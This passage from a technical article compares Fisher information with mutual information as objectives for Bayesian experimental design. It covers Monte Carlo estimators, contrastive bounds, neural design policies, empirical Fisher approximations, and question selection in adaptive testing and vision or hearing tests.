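In the Poisson example, the adversary can multiply the Fisher information about $\theta_1$ by any positive number $c$ and divide that about $\theta_2$ by the same number. The trace becomes $2\tau c+(1-\tau)/c$, and the adversary's best choice of $c$ reduces it to $2\sqrt{2\tau(1-\tau)}$. If the experimenter spends all the time on source 1, the adversary can make the trace arbitrarily small by letting $c$ approach zero. The experimenter's best defence is to divide the time equally between the two sources.

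Under the logarithmic score, the adversary has no effect, because a change of parameters with determinant 1 does not alter the value of any density. The optimal designs in the game are therefore the same as before, those that maximise mutual information.

The game also makes the computation easier. The determinant of an average is hard to maximise from random samples because the determinant of a noisy estimate is biased. The adversary's objective is an average, so each side can improve its choice in small steps using a few draws from the prior, or even one. The two sides' choices can cycle instead of converging. Prangle and colleagues saw no cycles in their examples but recommend checking for them and starting from several different designs.

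The repair is incomplete in three ways. It protects only against linear changes of parameters, and Prangle and colleagues leave nonlinear changes, such as taking logarithms, to future work. It also ignores how wide the prior is compared with the noise, so it divides the Poisson time equally even when only a few counts will arrive. Finally, because it averages the Fisher information matrix before taking the determinant, it can miss the failure it should prevent. If all 15 drug samples are taken at the same time, the matrix has determinant zero at every parameter value, but the average matrix can have a positive determinant because the combination of parameters that the data determine changes from one value to another. The prior average of the log-determinant would be minus infinity for this design.

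*Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes the wider trade-off for controlled dynamical systems. Fisher-based designs are particularly attractive when these systems are large, but they may not maximise the information gained.

### When the defects do not matter

Overstall objects to the trace only as a default, for investigators who have not considered whether Fisher information gain represents their aim or who may later want a non-Bayesian analysis. They should check that the design can determine all the parameters, or use the adversarial version. He calls his findings "inconsequential" if Fisher information gain accurately represents the aim of the experiment and a Bayesian analysis will follow. In that case, a proper prior guarantees a posterior even when the data cannot determine all the parameters, and the design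 maximises the expected gain by the chosen measure.

His first condition is hard to meet. An investigator who wants to maximise a sum of precisions must be content to know one parameter extremely well and another not at all, and must defend the units in which the sum is taken. This is more plausible when the parameters are of the same kind and play similar roles. In another example by Prangle and colleagues, the unknowns are the east–west and north–south slopes of a surface, to be estimated from measurements at 500 points in a square. The adversary hardly changed the parameters, because the design left neither slope poorly measured, and Prangle and colleagues conclude that the plain trace would also have worked well. Errors at neighbouring points were correlated, so the points' contributions did not simply add up, and Overstall's argument for putting all the points in one place did not apply.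 The search took 19.4 seconds on average. The points gathered in the corners when the correlation was very short-ranged and spread out across the square when it extended further.

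## How hard is each measure to compute?

In the drug study, maximising a determinant took seconds, while maximising mutual information took minutes or hours. Fisher information needs only derivatives of the log-likelihood at a chosen parameter value. Mutual information is the average of

$$\log p(y\mid\theta)-\log p(y),\qquad p(y)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

and the second term requires averaging the likelihood over the whole prior. For a coin toss this is easy, because there are only two outcomes and each integral has a formula. The drug study has a separate integral for every possible set of 15 concentrations, and none of them has a formula. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, call such problems "doubly intractable", since neither the outer average over data nor the integral inside it has an exact answer. The integral also sits inside a logarithm, so errors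 in estimating it do not average out.

### Nested Monte Carlo

The most direct method replaces both averages with random samples:

1. Draw a parameter value $\theta_i$ from the prior and simulate data $y_i$ from the likelihood.
2. Draw $M$ fresh values $\theta_{i1},\dots,\theta_{iM}$ from the prior, and average $p(y_i\mid\theta_{ij})$ over them to estimate $p(y_i)$.
3. Subtract the logarithm of this estimate from $\log p(y_i\mid\theta_i)$.
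4. Repeat $N$ times and average the results.

In one formula,

$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\log p(y_i\mid\theta_i)-\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^Mp(y_i\mid\theta_{ij})\right).$$

The estimate of $p(y_i)$ is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because a logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. Subtracting this logarithm makes the estimate of mutual information too high on average. For one toss of the coin under a flat prior, the excess is about $1/(6M)$ nats. With $M = 10$ inner samples, the estimate averages 0.211 nats, compared with the true 0.193, however large $N$ is.

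The bias shrinks as $1/M$ and the variance mainly as $1/N$. To balance the squared bias against the variance, $M$ should grow as $\sqrt N$. The total number of samples $W$ then grows as $N^{3/2}$, and the mean squared error shrinks as $W^{-2/3}$, compared with $W^{-1}$ for ordinary Monte Carlo. Reducing the typical error tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many samples, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo needs a hundred times as many.

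The bias also differs between designs. If the data narrow the plausible parameters to a thousandth of their prior volume, only about one inner sample in a thousand lands where the likelihood is non-negligible, so the estimate of $p(y)$ is poor. Huan and colleagues show that, in a linear model with four parameters, the bias is largest where the posterior is most concentrated and hides the location of the best design.

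People still use the plain method. *Matching Urban Flood Sensor Placement to Monitoring Objectives* (2026) applies it to every candidate sensor location. The method is harder to use while an experiment is running. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026) points out that evaluating one candidate stimulation intensity takes as many steps as the lengths of the two loops multiplied together.

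### Better sampling

If the slow step is a physical simulation, reusing samples can save time. When noise is added to the simulator's output, a single run at some $\theta$ lets us calculate the likelihood of any data set at that $\theta$ with little extra computation. The outer samples can then also serve as the inner ones, which reduces the number of simulations from $N(M+1)$ to $N$. Reuse introduces a negative bias, because the parameter value that generated each data set is also used to estimate its $p(y)$. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) leaves that value out, which removes the negative bias but keeps the positive bias of the ordinary method.

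Other methods improve the rate itself. Bartuska, Liu and Tempone (2026), in *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration*, summarise how the cost grows as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks:

| Method | Cost grows as | Extra work for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
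| Nested quasi-Monte Carlo | almost $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | about 10 times |
| Multilevel quasi-Monte Carlo | almost $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | about 8 times |

Multilevel methods compute most of the estimate from small inner samples and correct it with a few large ones. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random points with points that fill the space evenly. Its faster convergence requires smooth functions, but the logarithm falls steeply where the likelihood approaches zero. Bartuska and colleagues change the sampling distribution to control this, and take the median of several randomised estimates because a few outliers usually dominate the error of the mean. For sufficiently smooth models, the error of the inner integral then falls faster than any power of the sample size, though they can't guarantee this for the outer integral.

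In *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, Coons and Huan (2025) combine a few runs of an accurate simulator with many runs of correlated simulators that need less computation. This cut the estimator's variance by a factor of 10 to 100 in a nonlinear test problem and a turbulent flow problem. The bias from using a finite inner sample remains.

### Approximating the posterior or the prediction

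The Laplace approximation removes the inner loop. Long and colleagues' 2013 version assumes that the posterior is normal and centres it on the parameter value that generated the data. For normal noise of known size, it gives the corrected large-sample formula that Huang and Zhang used for neurons, in which only the Fisher information depends on the design. The formula needs only one average over the prior, and its error shrinks in proportion to the number of times the experiment is repeated. However, more computing is not guaranteed to lead to the right answer. For the sine wave with ten cycles, the formula would give 4.33 nats instead of the correct 1.70, however long the computer ran.

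Variational methods fit an adjustable distribution $q$ to simulated data. Any $q$ gives a bound:

$$H(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\log q(\theta\mid y)\ \le\ I(\theta;y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{q(y)}.$$

The lower bound is below the mutual information by the average divergence of the true posterior from $q(\theta\mid y)$, and the upper bound is above it by the divergence of the true $p(y)$ from $q(y)$. We can therefore tighten either bound by adjusting $q$, without knowing the true distribution.

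The gap that remains depends on which shapes $q$ can take. Suppose the posterior always has two equal normal peaks, 20 of their standard deviations apart, and $q$ must be a single normal distribution. The best $q$ covers both peaks and the empty space between them, and the lower bound is 1.61 nats below the true value. Neural networks can represent much more complicated shapes, but the investigator has to train them.

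Huan and colleagues show both bounds approaching the true value for a spectroscopy experiment. A nested Monte Carlo estimate from 1.58 million samples still appeared too high, although it used between 100 and 10,000 times as many samples as the variational estimates. The bounds are guaranteed only when the averages are exact, so an estimate from a finite sample can fall on the wrong side of the true value.

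### Contrastive bounds and their ceiling

Prior contrastive estimation, one of the slower methods in the drug study, makes a small change to nested Monte Carlo. It includes the parameter value that generated the data, $\theta_1$, among the $M$ values in the inner average:

$$I(\theta;y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta_1)}{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^Mp(y\mid\theta_j)}.$$

The other $M-1$ values, the contrast samples, come from the prior. The bound measures how well the data pick out the true value from this line-up. For the coin, the two methods approach the true 0.193 nats from opposite sides:

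| Values in the inner average | Nested Monte Carlo (nats) | Contrastive bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.211 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.191 |

A lower bound is safer to maximise than an overestimate, because a design can't score well through error in the inner average alone. But the contrastive bound can't exceed $\log M$, because the inner average is at least $p(y\mid\theta_1)/M$ and so the ratio is at most $M$. With 1,000 values the limit is 6.9 nats, so a design that yields 10 nats scores much the same as one that yields 15. The bound can't reach 10 nats without at least 22,000 values.

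Ao and Li (2024), in *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain*, show that the estimator with reused samples is a contrastive bound of this kind, and that the samples it needs grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They suggest estimating only how mutual information changes with the design, which is all an optimiser needs. If the simulated data vary smoothly with the design, this gradient is the average of

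$$\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta)-\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta'),$$

where $\theta$ generated the data, $\theta'$ is a draw from the posterior given those data, and $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the design. There is no longer a logarithm of an average. The price is having to sample from a posterior for every simulated data set. Ao and Li found this version reliable even when the mutual information was large, whereas a cheaper version that reuses samples worked well only when it was small.

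### Training a policy in advance

An adaptive experiment repeats the whole calculation before every measurement. Foster's doctoral thesis, *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (2021), describes a way to do the work beforehand. A neural network, called the policy, takes the measurements so far and returns the next design. During training, the policy runs simulated experiments, and an optimiser adjusts it to raise a contrastive bound on the information from the entire sequence of measurements. The trained policy can therefore choose a measurement that is useful mainly for the later measurements it makes possible. In the real experiment, choosing each design takes one pass through the network.

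In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) trained a policy to choose the voltage for an electric motor every 10 milliseconds while estimating two of its physical constants. The policy took 24 microseconds per choice. A rule that maximised a determinant based on Fisher information at the current best estimate took 7.4 milliseconds, and by the later steps it missed the deadline. The policy's choices also yielded more information, with a contrastive bound of 2.96 nats against 2.56 for the rule. But the rule was deliberately simple and looked only one step ahead.

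Training took hours on a supercomputer's graphics processors. The contrastive ceiling still applies, and Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu calculate that the best number of contrast samples grows only as the cube root of the simulation budget, because the rest of the budget should go to simulating more experiments. The policy must also be retrained if the prior changes a lot. *Active Inference with People* (2026) adds that such policies may be less suitable when the designs are separate items, since training relies on gradients.

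Recent work tries to make policies less dependent on the training prior. Hedman and colleagues pause the experiment at chosen points, calculate the posterior, and retrain the policy for the remaining steps. This improved the designs and used much less computing than starting afresh at every step, but it is unsuitable when decisions must be immediate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, instead train a policy that takes a new prior, or data from earlier experiments, as an extra input. A filter discards inputs that conflict with the measurements. On four test problems, reliable inputs sped up early learning, and misleading ones had little effect on the policy's performance. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains language models as policies.

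### When Fisher information has a formula

For many standard models, Fisher information needs no sampling at all. In an exponential family, one can write the likelihood as

$$p(y\mid\eta)=h(y)\exp\big(\eta^\top T(y)-A(\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a suitable version of the parameters, $T(y)$ is a summary of the data, and $A(\eta)$ makes the probabilities total one. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is $-A''(\eta)$, which doesn't involve the data. Fisher information is therefore $A''(\eta)$, with no average left to take. For the coin, $\eta$ is the log-odds and $A(\eta)=\log(1+e^\eta)$, and differentiating twice gives $\theta(1-\theta)$.

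For a simulator with normal noise of known covariance $\Gamma$, Fisher information is $G^\top\Gamma^{-1}G$, where $G$ now holds the derivatives of the simulator's output with respect to the parameters. Suppose each run takes one second and there are ten parameters. Estimating the derivatives at one parameter value takes eleven runs, one at that value and one with each parameter changed slightly. Averaging the Fisher information over 100 draws from the prior then takes about 18 minutes. For the same design, nested Monte Carlo with $N=10{,}000$ and $M=100$ takes nearly 12 days, or under three hours with reused samples.

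Evaluating the Fisher information matrix at a single best guess of the parameters takes the least computation. If the matrix can be computed exactly at each parameter value, averaging it over the prior takes only one loop and avoids the bias of nested Monte Carlo.

Some simulators, such as epidemic models with random contacts, can produce data but offer no way to calculate the probability of those data. Fisher information then loses its main advantage, because there is no log-likelihood to differentiate. One workaround treats a summary of the output as normally distributed and estimates how its mean changes with the parameter. But this estimated derivative is noisy, and squaring it biases the Fisher information upward. With 100 independent runs at each of two parameter values 0.2 apart, a parameter with no effect would appear to have a Fisher information of 0.5 on average.

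Mutual information is sometimes easier to compute than Fisher information for simulators whose likelihood cannot be evaluated, because its variational lower bound doesn't require the likelihood. In *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information*, Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann (2020) train a classifier to tell data simulated at a particular $\theta$ from data simulated across the whole prior. The classifier's output gives the ratio $p(y\mid\theta)/p(y)$, and the average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information. The method worked on examples from epidemiology and cell biology, though they note that efficient estimation in many dimensions remains an open problem.

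### Matrices too large to store

A neural network with a million weights has a Fisher information matrix with a trillion entries, which would fill about four terabytes. For seven billion weights, the matrix is 49 million times as large. Engineers therefore store only part of the matrix.

The simplest choice is the diagonal, which needs one number per weight. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) estimates it from a random batch of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) instead reuses the squared gradients that common training algorithms already store. But the diagonal leaves out every trade-off between parameters. For the straight line, four measurements at $x=1$ give a matrix whose entries are all 4, so its determinant is zero, but keeping only the diagonal raises the determinant to 16. Splitting the measurements evenly between the two ends gives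 a true determinant of 4 and a diagonal one of 8. The design that can't separate the intercept from the slope therefore scores higher under the approximation.

Block approximations keep the relations between weights in the same layer and drop those between layers. One block can still be enormous, so the method in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) splits it into two small matrices. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its outputs, which suggests

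$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this factorization replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. The approximation assumes that the sizes and directions of $a$ and $g$ are unrelated, which is rarely exactly true.

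A last-layer approximation keeps the correlations among the last layer's weights and treats all earlier weights as known. BAIT and the reward-model study both use this approximation. It works well when the features entering the last layer are already good, but it can't detect whether an example would teach the network a new feature.

### The empirical Fisher

The expectation in Fisher information is over labels that the model itself predicts. Many programs use the observed labels instead:

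$$\hat E=\sum_n\nabla\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\,\nabla\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)^\top.$$

Here $x_n$ is an input, $y_n$ its observed label, and $\nabla$ the derivative with respect to the weights. Engineers call this matrix the empirical Fisher. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, describes it as a common substitute for Fisher information, but the two need not be close. The matrix also differs from observed information because it uses squared slopes rather than curvature.

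In a regression with one weight, prediction $\theta x$ and noise variance 1, an example contributes $x^2$ to both the Fisher information and the observed information. It contributes $r^2x^2$ to the empirical Fisher, where $r$ is the prediction error. Early in training, the error might be ten noise standard deviations, which makes the empirical Fisher 100 times too large. Once the model fits the example to within a tenth of a standard deviation, the empirical Fisher is at least 100 times too small. An investigator who used it to measure what the model had learned from the existing labels would conclude that well-fitted examples had contributed almost nothing, and might pay for more of the same kind.

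The empirical and true Fisher matrices agree on average if the model is correct, its parameters are close to the truth, and there are plenty of data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet these conditions, and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had given a similar warning. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the difference can be especially large early in training and in models whose stated probabilities are unreliable. In *Affect and Effect* (2026), which classifies emotions from brain recordings, the empirical matrix needed about 500 examples to come close to the true one.

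Fixing this takes little computation: one can draw a label at random from the model's own prediction and use its gradient, which gives the right matrix on average. If there are only a few possible labels, one can average over all of them exactly. Chang and colleagues' method for choosing fine-tuning data instead takes gradients from the responses already written. Its log-determinant is therefore based on an empirical Fisher, and approximates mutual information less directly than it appears to from the formula.

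### Using Fisher information to estimate mutual information

Like the Laplace approximation, nested Monte Carlo can use Fisher information to estimate mutual information. It wastes most of its inner samples when it draws them from the prior. Huan and colleagues describe drawing them instead from a normal approximation to the posterior, $q(\theta)$, whose precision is computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood and the log-prior. Weighting each sample by $p(\theta)/q(\theta)$ corrects for the change.

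In a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, $q$ is the exact posterior. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)/q(\theta)$ equals $p(y)$ for every $\theta$, so a single inner sample gives $p(y)$ exactly and removes the bias. In other models, the approximation affects only how quickly the estimate converges, as long as $q$ covers the whole posterior. The approximation can fail badly if the posterior has heavy tails, or peaks that $q$ misses. Finding the centre of $q$ takes a separate optimisation for each of the $N$ simulated data sets, though centring $q$ on the parameter value that generated the data avoids this.

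Fisher information also helps when there are too many parameters to sample efficiently. In the linear model, only directions with a sizeable eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma F$ add much to mutual information. If only 50 of a million eigenvalues are sizeable, an algorithm can find those 50 by multiplying $\Sigma F$ by well-chosen vectors, without storing the full matrix.

In practice, the choice is therefore often between a rough objective that is easy to maximise and a more faithful one that is hard to maximise. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu compared the two on a simulated bioreactor, a tank in which microbes feed on a nutrient. Each design fixed 14 hourly feeding rates in advance to learn two growth parameters. One maximised a contrastive bound on mutual information, and the other maximised the determinant of the sum of the Fisher information and the prior precision.

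| Design | Contrastive bound (nats) | Error in maximum growth rate | Error in the second growth parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the contrastive bound | 3.34 | 0.0056 | 0.0415 |
| Maximises the Fisher-based determinant | 3.45 | 0.0044 | 0.0343 |

The Fisher-based design scored higher than the contrastive design even on the bound that the contrastive design was meant to maximise, so the search for the contrastive design must have failed to find the maximum. On this problem, imperfect optimisation lost more information than the normal approximation did.

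## How do the two compare in choosing questions for adaptive tests?

In a computerized adaptive test, a program updates its estimate of the examinee's ability after every answer and then picks the unused question that should be most informative about it. Examinees who answer well therefore get harder questions than those who struggle. Test developers usually measure informativeness by Fisher information, while researchers who measure eyesight and hearing in much the same way more often use mutual information. In simulated tests, the choice between the two measures matters mainly in the first ten to thirty questions.

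### A model of right and wrong answers

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which models the probability of a correct answer as a function of ability. In the two-parameter logistic model, someone with ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Developers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the answers of many earlier examinees, so during the test only the examinee's ability $\theta$ is unknown. They usually scale ability to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the population.

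The log-odds of a correct answer are $a(\theta-b)$. As with the coin, an answer has Fisher information $P(1-P)$ about the log-odds, and the change of parameter multiplies this by $a^2$:

$$F(\theta)=a^2P(\theta)\big(1-P(\theta)\big).$$

A question's Fisher information reaches its maximum, $a^2/4$, when the question's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. A program that maximises Fisher information at its current ability estimate therefore selects steep questions with difficulty close to that estimate.

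### An examinee with one of two abilities

Suppose an examinee's ability is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the program can ask one of two questions, both of difficulty 0.

| | Steep question ($a=5$) | Shallow question ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer at ability −1 | 0.7% | 27% |
| Chance of a correct answer at ability +1 | 99.3% | 73% |
| Fisher information at either ability | 0.166 | 0.197 |
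| Mutual information (nats) | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The shallow question has slightly more Fisher information at every candidate ability. But the steep question has almost six times as much mutual information, and its answer leaves little doubt about which ability is the true one.

At ability +1 the steep question's curve has levelled off, so someone with ability +1.1 would do almost as well as someone with ability +1. The shallow question's curve is still rising there, so that question is slightly better at telling +1 from +1.1. But no one in this example has ability +1.1, and the program needs to tell +1 from −1. Fisher information at +1 does not depend on how someone with ability −1 would answer.

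A correct answer to the steep question raises the log-odds in favour of the higher ability by 5, while a correct answer to the shallow one raises them by 1, so matching one right answer on the steep question takes five more right answers than wrong ones on shallow questions. If we make a question of difficulty 0 steeper and steeper, its Fisher information at these abilities peaks at 0.44, when $a$ is about 2.4, and then falls towards zero. Its mutual information keeps rising towards the maximum of one bit.

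### Chang and Ying's objection

*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) cites Frederic Lord's 1980 argument that a test should give each examinee the questions with the most Fisher information. This became the standard rule. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) attributes its wide use to its theoretical foundation and mathematical simplicity.

In *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (1996), Chang and Ying objected that the rule depends on an ability estimate that is poor early in the test, when the choice of question matters most. After three or four answers, the estimate may be far from the true ability, so a question's Fisher information at the estimate can be a poor guide to how useful the question is for measuring that person.

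The same problem arises when ability is continuous. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the current estimate is 0. A steep question that is rather too hard ($a=5$, $b=1$) has a Fisher information of 0.17 at that estimate, and a shallow question of matching difficulty ($a=1$, $b=0$) has 0.25, so the standard rule selects the shallow question. But the mutual information is 0.30 nats for the steep question and only 0.09 for the shallow one. The steep question separates the one examinee in six whose ability is above 1 from everybody else, which the standard rule doesn't take into account because it uses the Fisher information only at the current estimate.

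Chang and Ying proposed to measure how well a question separates the estimate $\hat\theta$ from other abilities, near and far. Their index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers expected at $\hat\theta$ and those expected at $\theta$:

$$K(\theta)=P(\hat\theta)\log\frac{P(\hat\theta)}{P(\theta)}+\big(1-P(\hat\theta)\big)\log\frac{1-P(\hat\theta)}{1-P(\theta)}.$$

The index integrates $K$ over an interval around $\hat\theta$ whose width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of questions asked. The curvature of $K$ at $\hat\theta$ is the Fisher information, so as the interval narrows, the index comes to rank questions as the standard rule does.

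Others replaced the interval with the posterior, or averaged Fisher information over the posterior instead of evaluating it at one point. Mutual information, which *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) writes as the expected divergence of the answers at each plausible ability from the overall prediction, needs no estimate of ability at all. In the two-ability example, the rules give the following values, which we can compare only within a row:

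| Rule | Steep question | Shallow question |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at the average ability, 0 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Fisher information averaged over the posterior | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Divergence from the average ability, averaged over the posterior | 1.81 | 0.120 |
| Divergence between two independent draws from the posterior | 2.47 | 0.231 |
| Posterior variance of $P(\theta)$ | 0.243 | 0.053 |
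| Mutual information (nats) | 0.653 | 0.111 |

The rule in the first row makes the right choice here, but only because it evaluates Fisher information at an ability that the examinee can't have. Averaging Fisher information over the posterior leads to the wrong choice. With the normal prior, averaging chooses correctly. It gives 1.20 for the steep question and 0.21 for the shallow one, because some plausible abilities lie close to 1, where the steep curve is rising.

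Chang and Ying also suggested that a question with low discrimination may be the safer choice while little is known about the examinee, because a question with a very steep response curve has almost no Fisher information over much of the ability range, whereas a shallow one has a little everywhere. But if the questions' difficulty is at the centre of a symmetric prior, the steeper question always has more mutual information. Right and wrong answers are then equally likely whatever the steepness, and a steeper curve makes the answer more predictable once ability is known. The steeper question also gives a lower expected squared error. A better argument for starting with shallow questions is that the bank has a limited number of steep ones, which are more useful once the program has a rough estimate of the examinee's ability.

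### What simulated tests show

Most simulations add a third parameter, $c$, the chance that someone with very low ability guesses correctly, which is about 0.25 when there are four options. Guessing makes an early estimate that is too high more harmful than one that is too low. A typical question in these simulations has a Fisher information of 0.051 about someone two units above its difficulty, but only 0.003 about someone two units below. If a weak examinee makes a few lucky guesses, the estimate rises too far, the standard rule picks questions that are much too hard, and the examinee mostly guesses at them.

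Chang and Ying found this pattern in their own simulations. One simulation drew 40-question tests from a bank of 254 reading questions from the 1992 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils. Their index reduced bias for simulated examinees with abilities of −2 and −1 but made essentially no difference at +1 and +2. It clearly lowered the mean squared error at −2, but at the other three abilities the improvement was pronounced only early in the test and had almost disappeared beyond 30 questions.

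*A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages* (Chen, Ankenmann and Chang, 2000) reported less encouraging results. It compared the standard rule with four others: Fisher information over an interval, Fisher information averaged over the posterior, and the same two versions of the divergence. Early in the test, all four did slightly better than the standard rule for abilities of −3 and −2. In tests of more than ten questions, no rule was more precise than the others.

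The most informative comparison comes from Sorrel, Barrada and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules*. They simulated 50,000 examinees from a normal population, using ten banks of 500 questions and tests of up to 20 questions. Two of their rules are close relatives of mutual information. One is the average divergence between two independent draws from the posterior, which equals

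$$I(\theta;y)+\mathbb{E}_\theta D\big(\bar p\,\|\,p(y\mid\theta)\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall prediction for the answer $y$. The first term is the mutual information, and the second is the same kind of average with the divergence reversed. The other rule is the posterior variance of $P(\theta)$. When that variance is small, dividing it by $2\bar P(1-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average chance of success, gives approximately the mutual information.

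The table gives the root mean squared error in ability after nine questions, first when the program uses the maximum likelihood estimate and then when it uses the posterior mean under a flat prior:

| Rule | Error, maximum likelihood | Error, posterior mean | Time per question (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at the estimate | 0.568 | 0.484 | 0.3 |
| Divergence from the estimate | 0.492 | 0.493 | 11.2 |
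| Divergence between two draws | 0.463 | 0.469 | 219.4 |
| Variance of $P(\theta)$ | 0.484 | 0.492 | 3.9 |

With maximum likelihood estimates, the standard rule clearly performs worst. But switching to the posterior mean removes most of its disadvantage, and the rule then beats two of the three alternatives. Much of the problem that Chang and Ying attributed to Fisher information therefore seems to come from evaluating it at a bad estimate. The maximum likelihood estimate is especially erratic early in the test, because it is infinite if all the answers so far are right.

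The comparison also varies widely with the examinee's ability, which the average doesn't show. With maximum likelihood estimates after ten questions, the error at an ability of −2 was 0.85 for the standard rule and 0.49 for the rule using the divergence between two draws. At +1.5, the standard rule was slightly better, at 0.39 against 0.43. The differences among the rules disappeared after about 17 questions with the posterior mean and about 20 with maximum likelihood.

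The differences disappear because the posterior narrows, and Kujala showed that mutual information is nearly proportional to Fisher information when the posterior is narrow. In these simulations, the typical error fell from about 0.45 after ten questions to about 0.28 after twenty. Ignoring guessing, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 25% to 75% over about 1.1 units of ability. After twenty questions, the plausible abilities therefore mostly span a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve relating ability to the chance of success.

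The rules often choose the same questions, even early in a test. *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Barrada, Olea and colleagues, 2009) compared six rules and recorded how often each one used each question. The most accurate rule chose questions by a divergence weighted by the likelihood. The correlation between its question usage and the standard rule's was 0.78 after five questions and 0.95 after twenty.

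Barrada and colleagues also compared the rules on security, which matters because examinees talk to each other and a testing company doesn't want everyone to see the same few questions. The likelihood-weighted rules were more accurate than the standard rule, but under those rules two random examinees shared more of their questions. Their own rule takes the geometric mean of Fisher information over an interval, which penalises questions that are informative only in a narrow range. It starts with shallow questions and saves the steep ones for later. With more than five questions, it was more accurate and more secure than the standard rule, though the likelihood-weighted rules remained the most accurate.

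*Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) compared mutual information with three other rules, one of them based on Fisher information, for choosing questions in tests that measure several abilities at once. Mutual information improved overall accuracy and had the smallest mean squared error over most of the ability range. It is slow to compute, though, because the program has to average over several dimensions while the examinee waits. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* therefore proposes a simpler score that also favours questions with uncertain predictions, and reports comparable accuracy in much less time.

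Some developers estimate each question's curve directly from data instead of assuming it is logistic. *Computerized adaptive testing under nonparametric IRT models* points out that the slope of such a curve may be badly estimated, which rules out choosing questions by Fisher information. It proposes using entropy and divergence instead, which need only the height of the curve.

### Measuring what people can see and hear

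An optometrist measuring the faintest pattern a patient can see has nearly the same problem. The patient's chance of responding correctly rises with the strength of the stimulus along a curve called the psychometric function. The strength of the stimulus corresponds to the difficulty of a question, and the optometrist can set it to any level. But the slope of the curve depends on the patient, so there are usually at least two unknowns.

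Early methods adjusted the stimulus by simple rules. A staircase, for example, weakens it after correct responses and strengthens it after errors. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, the later QUEST method places each trial at the current Bayesian estimate of the threshold (the stimulus strength at which the patient reaches a set rate of success). The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, instead chooses the stimulus that maximises mutual information. It assigns a probability to each point on a grid of possible thresholds and slopes, and before every trial it calculates the mutual information for each available stimulus. With two possible responses and two unknowns, this takes little computation and no nested sampling.

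QUEST+ extends the same idea to more parameters and more kinds of response. Adaptive design optimisation applies the idea to experiments on memory, choice and other parts of cognition. Its unknowns can include which of several models is right, as *Knowing what to know* describes.

Psi's advantage over older methods depends on which parameter the experimenter wants to estimate. In the simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, Psi estimated thresholds about as well as good staircases did, but estimated slopes better. Fisher information explains the difference. A trial at the threshold provides no Fisher information about the slope of a logistic curve, because changing the slope doesn't change the chance of success there. If there is no guessing, the D-optimal design for estimating both parameters puts half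 the trials where the patient succeeds 18% of the time and half where the patient succeeds 82% of the time. Theorems by Paninski and Kujala show that a rule that maximises mutual information trial by trial approaches this design in the long run. In the simulations, Psi did jump between stimuli with high and low success rates, while the staircases settled near the threshold. According to the paper, Psi may have had an unfair advantage, because simulations often give it the true shape of the curve.

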